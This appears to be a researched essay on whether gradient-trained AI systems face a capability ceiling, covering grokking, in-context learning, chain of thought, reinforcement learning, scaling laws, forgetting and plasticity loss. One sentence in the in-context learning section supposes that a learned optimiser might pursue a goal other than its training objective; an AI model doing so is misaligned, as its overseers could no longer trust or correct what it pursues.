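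A single weight w with the loss log(1 + e^(−w)) shows why progress is so slow. The loss falls as w increases, but the slope shrinks almost as fast as e^(−w). After a time t, w is only about ln t, so it takes a thousand times as long to reach 13.8 (t = 1,000,000) as to reach 6.9 (t = 1,000). An exact rule for comparing binary numbers also needs carefully balanced weights, because each bit has to count for more than all the lower bits together. Larger steps can speed up training on simple problems like this one, but György and colleagues say it is unclear whether they would help with large language models.

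The choice of examples also mattered. When they drew the training examples at random from the cases closest to the boundary between "yes" and "no", the amount of data needed to learn an exact rule grew exponentially with the length of the numbers. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Van den Broeck, who set a transformer's starting weights so that it solved a type of logic problem perfectly. Further training on correct examples of the same problem lowered the average loss but made the transformer worse at solving the problem exactly.

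György and colleagues' own experiment with transformers used simple logic puzzles. A typical puzzle gives the rule "if frail then grumpy" and the fact "frail", and asks whether "grumpy" follows. The puzzles were generated in two ways, and in earlier work a network trained on puzzles of one kind solved those almost perfectly but not the others. György and colleagues trained a ten-layer transformer on the first kind, with and without written reasoning that derived one new fact at a time. With the reasoning, its accuracy was 100% on new puzzles of the first kind and 99.9% on the second, much better than without it.

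György and colleagues would still count 99.9% accuracy as a failure. If the errors were independent, such a system would have only a 37% chance of solving 1,000 puzzles in a row. But people also make slips in long calculations, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence, so exactness is too strict a condition for matching people. Their argument about safety is better, since even rare mistakes could be catastrophic once a system has enough power to act.

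People get close to exactness by checking their work or by handing it to a machine that follows fixed rules. AI systems can do this too. In AlphaProof, for example, a learned network suggests steps in a mathematical proof and a formal system rejects any that are invalid, so a mistake by the network wastes time but does not produce a false proof. However, the guarantee covers only the formal version of the problem, and a person or an AI system has to translate the question into that form. György and colleagues cite a 2025 system whose translations were correct 76% of the time on familiar kinds of problem and 46% of the time on unfamiliar ones.

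## Can a simple training rule produce a system that reasons in richer ways?

Gradient descent is the outer optimiser, the process that shapes the system, and it normally stops when training ends. The procedure that the finished system carries out is called the learned algorithm.

A learned algorithm does not necessarily share the limits of the training rule that produced it. For example, someone could find a sorting program by making random edits and keeping those that help it sort more lists correctly. The finished program would sort quickly and exactly, without trying anything at random. Similarly, natural selection produced animals that plan, although it has no foresight itself.

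This argument removes one reason to expect a limit, but it doesn't show that gradient descent will find a rich algorithm. The network must be able to express the algorithm, and training must find it. For example, networks that could represent every hidden parity did not learn them. Researchers have to look inside trained networks to see which algorithms training does find.

### An algorithm for clock arithmetic

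Researchers have worked out in full the algorithm that one small transformer uses to do modular addition. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained this network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Modular addition is addition on a clock, here with 113 hours numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no hint that 5 comes after 4. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

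The network soon memorised its training pairs but did badly on new pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

The finished network turns addition into rotation. It represents the number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), which give the position of a point on a circle at the angle wa. Here w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k. The network then combines the two inputs using the identity

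cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and the matching identity for the sine. Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. Sums above 112 need no special treatment, because a full turn of the circle leads back to the start.

With a single value of k, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 instead of 1, because 8 × 14 is 112, which is almost a full turn. The network used five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 would score about 1.4.

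Nanda and colleagues first noticed that the network's weights and internal activity repeated in regular waves, then tested their explanation by altering the network. Of its 512 hidden units, 433 closely matched simple formulas in sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing these units with the formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%.

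They also found that the algorithm formed gradually, between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on new pairs was still poor. Training included weight decay, a steady pull of all weights towards zero, and the trigonometric solution needed smaller weights than the memorised one. Weight decay therefore eventually removed the memorised answers. Without it or some similar pressure, the network never became accurate on new pairs. In this case, at least, we can identify part of the inductive bias that led training to a general solution rather than a memorised one.

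The training objective included nothing about circles or trigonometry. Training only raised the probability of the correct answer, yet it produced a procedure that works on pairs the network had never seen. The inputs were arbitrary symbols, so the network had to construct the circle itself, even if, as Chollet could reply, the circle is a smooth manifold and the network interpolates on it.

Whether a simple training rule can produce richer reasoning seems to depend on feature learning. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) reports that infinitely wide networks in the lazy regime, whose features stay fixed, do not grok modular tasks. A training rule can also lead to different algorithms. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), earlier researchers found that transformers solve modular addition with either a "Clock" algorithm, which resembles how people read a clock, or a less familiar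 "Pizza" algorithm.

The algorithm is also narrow, since it works only for a clock with 113 hours. The network would need further training to handle one with 114. Nanda and colleagues point out that their analysis took much manual work and that larger models use many more mechanisms to solve harder tasks. They showed that gradient descent can find an exact algorithm, but a general reasoner would need to learn new procedures without retraining.

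### Learning from examples in the prompt

Language models can, to some extent, learn a task from examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. If a prompt contains "sea: mer, dog: chien, bread:", a capable model will answer "pain", having worked out from the two examples that the task is to translate into French. The model's weights stay fixed, so any learning takes place in its temporary internal state.

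In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed that the procedure inside a transformer can itself be gradient descent. Their construction uses attention, the operation by which a transformer moves information between positions in its input. Each position produces a key and a value, and the position receiving information produces a query. The layer multiplies each value by the dot product of its key and the query, then adds up the results. Standard attention also rescales the dot products with a function called softmax, but their construction omits this step.

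Suppose the prompt contains N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a new input x, and the task is to predict y with a linear model y = wx. If w starts at zero, one step of gradient descent on the squared error, with learning rate η, leads to the prediction

(η/N) · (y₁(x₁ · x) + … + y_N(x_N · x)).

An attention layer computes exactly this if its keys are the xᵢ, its values are the yᵢ, its query is x, and it multiplies the result by η/N.

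One example uses the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input 3 and a learning rate of 0.4. Gradient descent starts at w = 0, where the slope of the loss is −5, and moves to w = 2, which predicts 6. The attention layer multiplies the query 3 by the keys 1 and 2 to get 3 and 6. It multiplies these by the values 2 and 4 and adds the results to get 30, then multiplies by 0.4/2 to get the same prediction, 6, without storing w.

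Von Oswald and colleagues then checked whether training finds this solution. They trained a single attention layer on a stream of newly generated random regression problems, each with ten examples. The trained layer did exactly as well as one step of gradient descent with the best learning rate. After a simple correction for scale, its weights matched the hand-built ones, and averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged. When the inputs were larger than any in training, the trained and hand-built layers got worse in the same way.

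Transformers with several layers did better on this task than the same number of ordinary gradient steps, so the outer optimiser had produced an inner one that improved on plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues matched these transformers with a modified method that also shrinks the inputs between steps in the directions where they vary most. This evens out the steep and flat directions that slow ordinary gradient descent.

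These were small models trained only on regression problems, and the match was worse with standard softmax attention. But Von Oswald and colleagues suggested that language models learn in context through similar mechanisms.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that the hand-built construction proves that some transformer weights carry out gradient descent, but not that ordinary pretraining produces such weights. Language models learn from natural text rather than lists of regression problems, and their weights look quite different from the hand-built ones. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, an open language model, the construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero. The real matrices are much less sparse.

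Shen and colleagues also point out that gradient descent on the average loss gives the same result whatever the order of the examples, whereas language models are sensitive to their order. This rules out the simplest version of the hypothesis, but not every version, because gradient descent on one example at a time does depend on order. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes an analysis in which the construction becomes this sequential kind of gradient descent when each position can attend only to earlier ones, as in most language models. Its step size is fixed and does not guarantee the best solution. The survey describes the mechanism of in-context learning as an open question.

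The argument about ceilings doesn't depend on the mechanism behind this learning. A model with fixed weights can learn a task from a few examples, so its learning at that point isn't restricted to the rule that trained it. A learned optimiser might also pursue a goal other than the training objective, but that concerns safety rather than ability.

### What written steps add

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of operations in sequence before producing each token (a word or part of a word). This limits what it can compute for a single token, even with ideal weights.

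Given five coloured cups in a row and a long list of instructions to swap pairs of them, a person can find the final order by updating the arrangement after each swap. This simulates a finite-state machine, a device with a fixed set of states that changes state with each symbol it reads. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, by Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), cites earlier results implying that no transformer that answers immediately can do this for lists of every length, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory. Such transformers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, using a number of components that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length. A large enough transformer could still handle short lists of swaps.

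The limit changes if the transformer can write intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, and read them back. In the cup problem, it can write down the arrangement after each swap, so each step needs only the previous arrangement and the next instruction. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how the limit depends on the number of steps for an input of length n.

| Intermediate steps | What the transformer can solve |
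|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | At most slightly more, and still not whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| Proportional to n | Any finite-state machine |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. This covers most of what people normally consider feasible computation, including the Gaussian elimination that solves hidden parities.

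In Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a general computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each written token records one step of the machine, including what it wrote and which way it moved. To read the tape, the transformer adds up the past moves to get the machine's current position, then looks up what the machine last wrote there. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that transformers can simulate any Turing machine if the number of steps is unlimited. It also reports that essentially all known results for transformers without written steps still place them inside TC⁰.

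The proof assumes an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified architecture. It also ignores how much computation the steps require. For an input of 10,000 tokens, a model taking n² steps would write 100 million tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is likely to be intractable in practice.

The fixed-depth limit is real, but it comes from the architecture, so it would also apply if a process other than gradient descent set the weights. Letting the model write out intermediate steps before it answers removes the limit without changing the training rule.

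However, these theorems show only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. Writing out steps also helps only if the steps are useful. Training on worked solutions can teach a model to write useful steps, as it did for György and colleagues' logic puzzles, but someone has to supply the solutions. Reinforcement learning might let a model discover such steps by itself.

### Does reinforcement learning create new reasoning?

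In the most common form of reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model writes several solutions to a problem and a program checks each final answer. Gradient descent then makes the successful solutions more likely. This training greatly improves scores in mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether the model learns new ways of reasoning or just uses existing ones more reliably.

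*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this training using pass@k. The model makes k attempts at each problem, and the problem counts as solved if at least one attempt is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its expected score on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

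Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a set on each attempt, while the trained model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 1% of them on average and the trained model solves 50%. With 256 attempts, the base model solves about 92% on average, while the trained model still solves 50%. Allowing many attempts therefore reveals solutions that the base model can produce but rarely does.

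Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On a set of science and maths problems called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead with 128 attempts. In another experiment, as training continued, the one-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the score with 256 attempts fell.

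Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score, because the maths checker tests only the final answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the models' solutions to the hardest problems they had solved in GSM8K, the set of primary-school problems. For 24 of the base model's 25 problems, at least one solution had valid reasoning. The pattern was the same in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is nearly impossible.

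They also found that the base model already gave a high probability to the kinds of solutions the trained model wrote, although they checked this on only two problems. They concluded that current methods do not go beyond the base model's abilities. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did raise the base model's score even at large k.

This fits Morris and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning can work with only 13 trained parameters. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also supports this. It examines 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token but solved after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The paper attributes most of the gain from short training to formatting, but finds that longer training also modestly improves reasoning.

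Problems that the base model never solves are a better test of whether reinforcement learning can add anything new. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, built such problems from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players design factories that sort robots. They wrote new puzzles and invented a programming language for them, so no model could have seen the solutions in pretraining. On one family of puzzles, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each.

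Ordinary reinforcement learning failed too. The method learns from differences in reward between attempts, so it has no gradient if every attempt scores zero. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. This helped at first, but progress stopped after about 100 steps, with the model still solving almost no puzzles completely. When they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps and then suddenly climbed to nearly 100%. The score on the 100 test puzzles rose from 0% to 100%.

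Failing all 128 attempts at each puzzle doesn't prove that the base model could never succeed. Across 100 puzzles, 12,800 failures are compatible with an average success rate of up to about 1 in 4,000. But each training step used 768 attempts, so at that rate the model would have succeeded about once every five or six steps, giving ordinary reinforcement learning some successes to learn from. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed, which suggests that the true rate was even lower.

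Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a correct solution given enough attempts. "Already in the base model" therefore means "likely enough to turn up in a few hundred or a thousand attempts", and where to set that limit is partly a matter of convention. Suppose a solution requires 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises the reliability of each step to 95%, it will succeed more than a third of the time. The complete solution is then new in practice, even though the base model could already produce every step.

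Later work suggests that the main obstacle is finding the first successes. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) tests models on maths problems that their base models fail to solve in 1,024 attempts. Current reinforcement learning methods solved only a modest share of these. The paper contrasts these methods with training on a stronger model's solutions, and concludes that the problem may be exploration rather than an inability to learn. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a teacher guides the model on problems at or beyond the edge of its ability, and reinforcement learning then consolidates the new methods. This raised scores for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, both when they had one attempt at each problem and when they had 256.

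Partial credit and guidance from a teacher help in much the same way as the intermediate labels that made parity learnable. Yue and colleagues seem to be right about the common method they tested, but Sun and colleagues' result is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can sometimes go beyond the base model. It is less clear how far the new abilities extend. Sun and colleagues also trained models to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The models did fairly well on harder versions and new combinations of familiar elements, but poorly on problems that required a qualitatively different approach.

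Even if Yue and colleagues were right about all reinforcement learning, that would not show that gradient-based learning has a limit, because the base model also got its abilities from gradient descent. But if reinforcement learning could only bring out what the model had learned in pretraining, progress beyond human knowledge would have to come from pretraining on text that people wrote, or from something outside the model.

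### Language models inside an evolutionary search

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, combines Gemini language models with an evolutionary search. A user supplies a starting program and a second program that scores candidates. The language models read some of the better candidates found so far and propose changes to the code. The system runs and scores each new version, keeps promising ones in a database, and uses them in later prompts. The language models' weights stay fixed during the search, and no gradient passes through the scoring program.

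One of its results was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. The new method can be applied repeatedly to the blocks of larger matrices, so the saving grows with their size.

Both the evolutionary search and the language models contributed. In DeepMind's own tests, performance fell when the researchers removed the evolutionary loop or used only a smaller language model. A critic can object, as with AlphaGo, that the networks needed help from a search. But the search works only because gradient descent trained the models to propose sensible changes, as random edits to a program nearly always break it.

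AlphaEvolve is therefore compatible with a limit on what a language model can do in a single answer, or even in many independent attempts. But it is evidence against the stronger claim that a system built around gradient-trained models can only recombine known solutions without improving on them. AlphaEvolve works only on problems where a program can score candidate solutions automatically. A program can easily check a proposed method for matrix multiplication, but no comparable program exists to judge a new scientific theory or a political strategy.

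Hybrids such as AlphaEvolve test the ceiling claim if it covers any system whose main abilities come from gradient-based training. If the claim covers only gradient descent with no other search, it doesn't apply to AlphaEvolve, or to many of the AI systems people might build. A critic who chooses between these readings only after seeing the result can dismiss any counterexample as outside the claim's scope.

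## What do gradient-trained systems still lack, and have predicted ceilings held?

Most critics of gradient-based learning argue from examples rather than theorems. They point to things that people do well and trained networks do badly, such as learning from little experience or continuing to learn for a lifetime. These shortcomings might come from gradient descent itself, from the data, or from the way developers currently use the method.

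### Learning from little experience

Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, estimate that a child hears 2 to 7 million words a year, or at most 84 million by age 12. Language models typically train on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a child hears.

Gradient descent uses data inefficiently partly because its steps have to be small. Someone who hears once that a colleague has moved to Lisbon can use the fact straight away. Training a network once on the same fact changes its weights only slightly, and a step large enough to store the fact would disturb much of the other information those weights encode.

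The BabyLM Challenge is an annual competition to train the best language model on a child-sized amount of text. Entrants get 100 million words in one track and 10 million in another. More than half of the first year's text was transcribed or scripted speech, and about 40% came from sources meant or suitable for children. The first-year winners beat Llama 2, a model trained on trillions of words, in the competition's own evaluation.

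That result is a weaker rebuttal than it sounds. The tests covered grammar, language understanding after fine-tuning, and a model's inductive bias, and the winners are clearly much less capable than a modern chatbot. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) notes that models of this size still struggle to learn from examples in a prompt. It also reports that the 2024 entries that used more computation tended to score higher. Some of the apparent data efficiency therefore came from repeated passes over the same text. The organisers now allow only about ten passes, because no child hears the same sentence hundreds of times.

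Entrants have tried giving models several of the advantages that people usually credit children with. Many ordered the text from easy to hard, which mostly didn't help. In 2025 none of the models trained with images beat the organisers' baselines, and none of those that learned by interacting with another model beat the best text-only entries. Many of the improvements came from changing the training task. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the 2025 winner among models trained on 10 million words hid words for the model to fill in, and adapted which words it hid as training went on. These are small projects with modest budgets, so their failures are weak evidence about what children gain from seeing and talking.

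Driving offers a similar comparison. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the magazine Transformer about alternatives to large language models, compares the 50 supervised hours that a learner driver needs in Florida with the more than 200 million miles that Waymo's self-driving cars have covered on real roads, plus billions in simulation.

Before those 50 hours, however, the learner driver has spent some sixteen years watching objects move and steering a body around them. The comparable machine is a pretrained model given a new task, and here the gap is much smaller, since language models can pick up a task from two or three examples in a prompt. Gradient descent still needs a lot of data to produce a system with that ability. This matters most where nobody can supply the data, as in a new branch of science or a rare kind of accident.

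### What more data and larger models buy

Developers predict the effect of extra data and parameters with scaling laws. The best-known form is

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ,

where L is a language model's average loss per token on new text, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both.

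In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. With only 100 million tokens, roughly a childhood's worth, the last term alone would be about 2.4. That is well outside the range of the original experiments, but it gives an idea of how much this kind of training depends on data.

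Returns to scale diminish quickly. Making both the model and the dataset ten times larger takes about 100 times as much computation and lowers the loss from 1.94 to 1.81. A second tenfold increase in both lowers it only to 1.75. Someone who plotted these losses might conclude that the method was nearing its limit.

Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because a writer can often continue a text in several ways. E is this remaining loss, not a ceiling on ability. No one knows E precisely. A 2024 re-analysis of the same experiments put it at about 1.82.

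The loss is also an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard problem, and a better model raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 99%. The loss on that token falls by ln 99, or about 4.6, but the average falls by less than 0.0005. This drop would be hard to notice on a loss curve, although the model has gone from failing such problems to solving them.

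Small gains also add up over long tasks. If each step of a task has an independent 1% chance of failing, a system has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. Halving the failure rate to 0.5% doubles that to about 138 steps, and each further halving doubles it again. Real mistakes are not independent, and a system can sometimes notice and repair them, but steady improvement in each step can still rapidly increase the length of task a system can finish.

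Scaling laws describe pretraining, so they leave out what reinforcement learning and written reasoning add afterwards. They can still be useful for tracking pretraining itself. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its base models changed over time and has suggested perplexity as a measure of progress. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between seven equally likely tokens.

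### Forgetting

A network that learns one task and then trains on another tends to lose the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a model has three weights, a, b and c, which start at 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Its answer to an old question is a + b, and its answer to a new question is b + c. The old answer starts at 1, which is correct, but the new answer starts at 0.5 and should be 2. Training on the new question alone raises b and c equally, to 1.25 and 0.75, because both affect the new answer equally. This corrects the new answer, but the old answer also depends on b, so it rises to 1.75 and is now wrong.

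The model could have answered both questions correctly, for instance with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Gradient descent would have found a joint solution if the training data had included both questions. The model got the old question wrong because the new objective did not penalise mistakes on it.

The standard remedies are to mix old examples in with the new ones, penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, or set aside separate parts of the network for separate tasks. Developers who want to add a lot of new material often train a new network on everything instead, which may cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

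### Losing the ability to learn

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, studied a different problem, in which a network gradually becomes worse at learning anything new. They trained networks on a long sequence of tasks, each of which was to tell apart two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder, so any fall in accuracy had to come from the network. Well-tuned networks reached up to 88% accuracy on new images in early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear model, or worse.

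They found the same decline in a simulated ant that learned to walk by reinforcement learning. Even when its surroundings stayed the same, the ant improved for about 3 million time steps and then got worse, and after 20 million it failed every time. Most of its network's units had become dormant. A dormant ReLU unit outputs zero for every input, so the gradient for its incoming weights is also zero, and gradient descent cannot reactivate it.

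Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a tiny share of the least-used units to new random values at every step. It kept networks learning for as long as the experiments ran. They conclude that gradient descent is not enough for continual learning and needs a random component not derived from gradients. Their own results are more favourable to gradient descent than this conclusion suggests. In the ImageNet experiment, a simple penalty on large weights, which is just another term in the objective, kept accuracy rising for at least 5,000 tasks. The penalty worked less well for the ant, where it made the weights so small that the ant never settled on a good way of walking.

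Until recently, nearly all this evidence came from small networks and images. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of each at a time. After each round, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not in the rotation, and recorded how quickly its loss fell. At first, training on the other languages helped most of the models learn Vietnamese, but eventually more of it made every model learn Vietnamese more slowly. The two smallest models, with 5 and 12 million parameters, started getting worse right after the first round, and one with 83 million only after the seventh.

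A power law fitted the onset fairly well:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269,

where P is the number of parameters, leaving out those that only represent the vocabulary, and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins. For a billion parameters, T is about 360, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This agrees with an earlier finding that billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining. For 7 billion parameters the formula gives about 9 trillion tokens, so seven times the parameters buy only five times the training.

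Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that scale delays the problem without removing it, and they describe the effect as relatively small. The largest model they tested had 314 million parameters, so everything beyond that is extrapolation. The formula would put the onset at roughly 80 trillion tokens for a model with 100 billion parameters. An onset that late may hardly matter in a single training run, but it would matter for a system meant to keep learning for decades. They also found the decline in small models trained on all eight languages at once, so abrupt changes of task cannot be the whole cause. Dormant units, growing weights and attention that had become too diffuse or too concentrated each accompanied the decline in some models but not in others.

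Researchers have proposed other remedies. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) finds that raising the effective learning rate again can restore much of a network's early ability to learn features. *FIRE* (2026) resets weights to try to keep old knowledge while making room for new. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) shows that networks lose less plasticity when tasks change gradually, as they usually do outside the laboratory. None of these has yet become a standard way to keep a large language model learning while people use it. Developers normally freeze the weights before release, which is probably the clearest difference between current systems and people.

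### Tangled representations

Two networks can produce the same output in very different ways. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary training tends to find the worse way. Their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Visitors picked the ones they liked from 15 at a time, and the site produced variations on those. Each picture came from a small network that took in a pixel's coordinates and returned its colour.

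One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network, by stochastic gradient descent, to produce the same picture, and it did so almost perfectly. They then mapped what every hidden unit in both networks did across the picture. The bred network computed the left and right halves in the same way from an early layer on, and separate units handled features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the units showed irregular patterns, and symmetry appeared only at the output.

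Kumar and colleagues changed one weight at a time in each network. In the bred network, one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth and another made it wink, but every change they tried in the trained network smeared the picture. They describe the trained network's representation as fractured, because it handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because things that should be independent affect each other.

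They suspect that large models have the same fault. GPT-3 could add up three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but gave the wrong total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese in all three attempts. A system with a single procedure for addition would work the same way whatever it was counting. In 2025, an image generator from OpenAI could draw a man with an extra thumb but not an ape with one.

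GPT-4 gets the chicken example right. Kumar and colleagues accept that the larger model may have learned one general procedure or may simply have covered more cases, and that its behaviour alone cannot show which. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute with ordinary tests, because a network that passes them all might still be a patchwork, as the skull network was.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, predicted that networks with such representations would forget less when retrained. They built a network by hand to compute the absolute value of x as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and trained other networks to do the same. Then they retrained each network on positive numbers only, first towards a shallower slope and then back, for 20 rounds. Afterwards, the hand-built network still handled negative numbers well, while the trained ones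 had forgotten much more. The skull networks behaved the same way when training covered only part of the picture. The bred skull kept its shape through 30 rounds, while the trained one gradually lost its shape.

The advantage disappeared when the new target, such as a saw-tooth wave or an X painted over one side of the skull, did not fit the network's structure. The hand-built network also forgot more when the slope changed in one jump instead of several small steps. These are toy problems, and in both cases people produced the well-organised network, either by designing it or through their choices on a website.

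Gradient descent may not be the cause of bloated networks, though. Kumar and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm worked towards a fixed target picture, without people selecting the images. It also produced bloated networks, which suggests that the bloat comes from pursuing one fixed objective. Gradient descent can also find simple solutions. In the clock-arithmetic network, weight decay eventually favoured a single trigonometric procedure over a memorised table.

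Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) took this further in *Are UFOs Real?* by adding a second network that learns to compress the first one's internal activity. The first network's objective then rewards activity that is easy to compress, which favours regular patterns. On division with a 97-hour clock, an ordinary transformer with weight decay took about 79,000 steps to generalise. The typical run with the added objective needed about a twelfth as many steps as the typical run without it. That count excludes the computation used to train the second network, and nobody has shown that the method helps a large language model. The method still uses gradient descent, but with a better objective.

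### Cause and effect

A tangled network may make the same predictions as a tidy one about everything it has observed, but different ones about what would happen if someone changed something. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) connects this problem with tangled representations to an older complaint about machine learning, that it learns correlations and not causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, the best-known advocate of this complaint, distinguishes three levels of question: what to expect after seeing something, what would happen after doing something, and what would have happened if things had gone differently.

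A hospital's records can show why the levels differ. Suppose doctors give a drug mostly to patients who are severely ill.

| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 40 of 80 | 8 of 20 |
| Mildly ill | 18 of 20 | 64 of 80 |
| All patients | 58 of 100 | 72 of 100 |

A model trained only on who took the drug and who recovered will learn that patients on the drug recover less often. This is a correct prediction about the hospital's patients, but it is wrong as advice because the drug helps both the severely ill and the other patients. Half of the patients are severely ill, so 70% would recover if everyone took the drug and 60% if nobody did.

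A larger network or a longer training run would not help, because the two columns of totals don't record how ill the patients were. A model fitted by gradient descent to the results of a randomised trial would learn the right figures. But even a trial can't answer every question on the third level. Recovery rates of 70% with the drug and 60% without it would arise if the drug saved 10% of patients and harmed nobody, but also if it saved 40% and harmed 30%. Working out whether a particular patient would have recovered without the drug requires further assumptions about how it works.

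The limit Pearl describes therefore applies to any learner that only observes passively, including a human doctor with the same records. People get around it by experimenting and by learning from others who have. Systems trained by reinforcement learning also act and get feedback from the results, and language models are trained on accounts of many experiments. Whether they then reason well about causes is a separate, empirical question. Kumar and colleagues cite studies in which language models handled familiar situations well but did much worse under unusual assumptions, such as arithmetic in base 9.

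### World models and program search

Yann LeCun, who left Meta in 2025 and launched the company AMI Labs, thinks language models have the wrong objective. A system that predicts raw data, whether words or pixels, must also predict details that don't matter, such as the position of every leaf on a tree. He proposes a system that compresses what it sees into a more abstract state and predicts how that state will change, so that it can simulate actions before taking them. In one test of this approach, a robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved unfamiliar objects on command. For now, according to Transformer, this kind of planning works only for short and specific tasks.

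LeCun's designs are also neural networks trained with gradients, so even if he is right that the present training objective has a ceiling, gradient-based learning may not have one. It is also unclear how much of a world model systems already learn from ordinary prediction. Kumar and colleagues describe a transformer that was trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and learned to track the board state. Closer inspection showed that it did this with many local rules of thumb, so people on either side of the question can cite the result as evidence.

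François Chollet argues that deep networks interpolate. He also holds that solving an unfamiliar problem means finding a new program, and that gradient descent is badly suited to this. Changing a plus sign to a minus sign can alter everything a program does, and there is no halfway point between the two, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. A discrete search can test whole programs, but the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. With ten possible instructions at each of ten steps, there are 10 billion programs to try. If a trained network can narrow each step to two likely instructions, only 1,024 remain.

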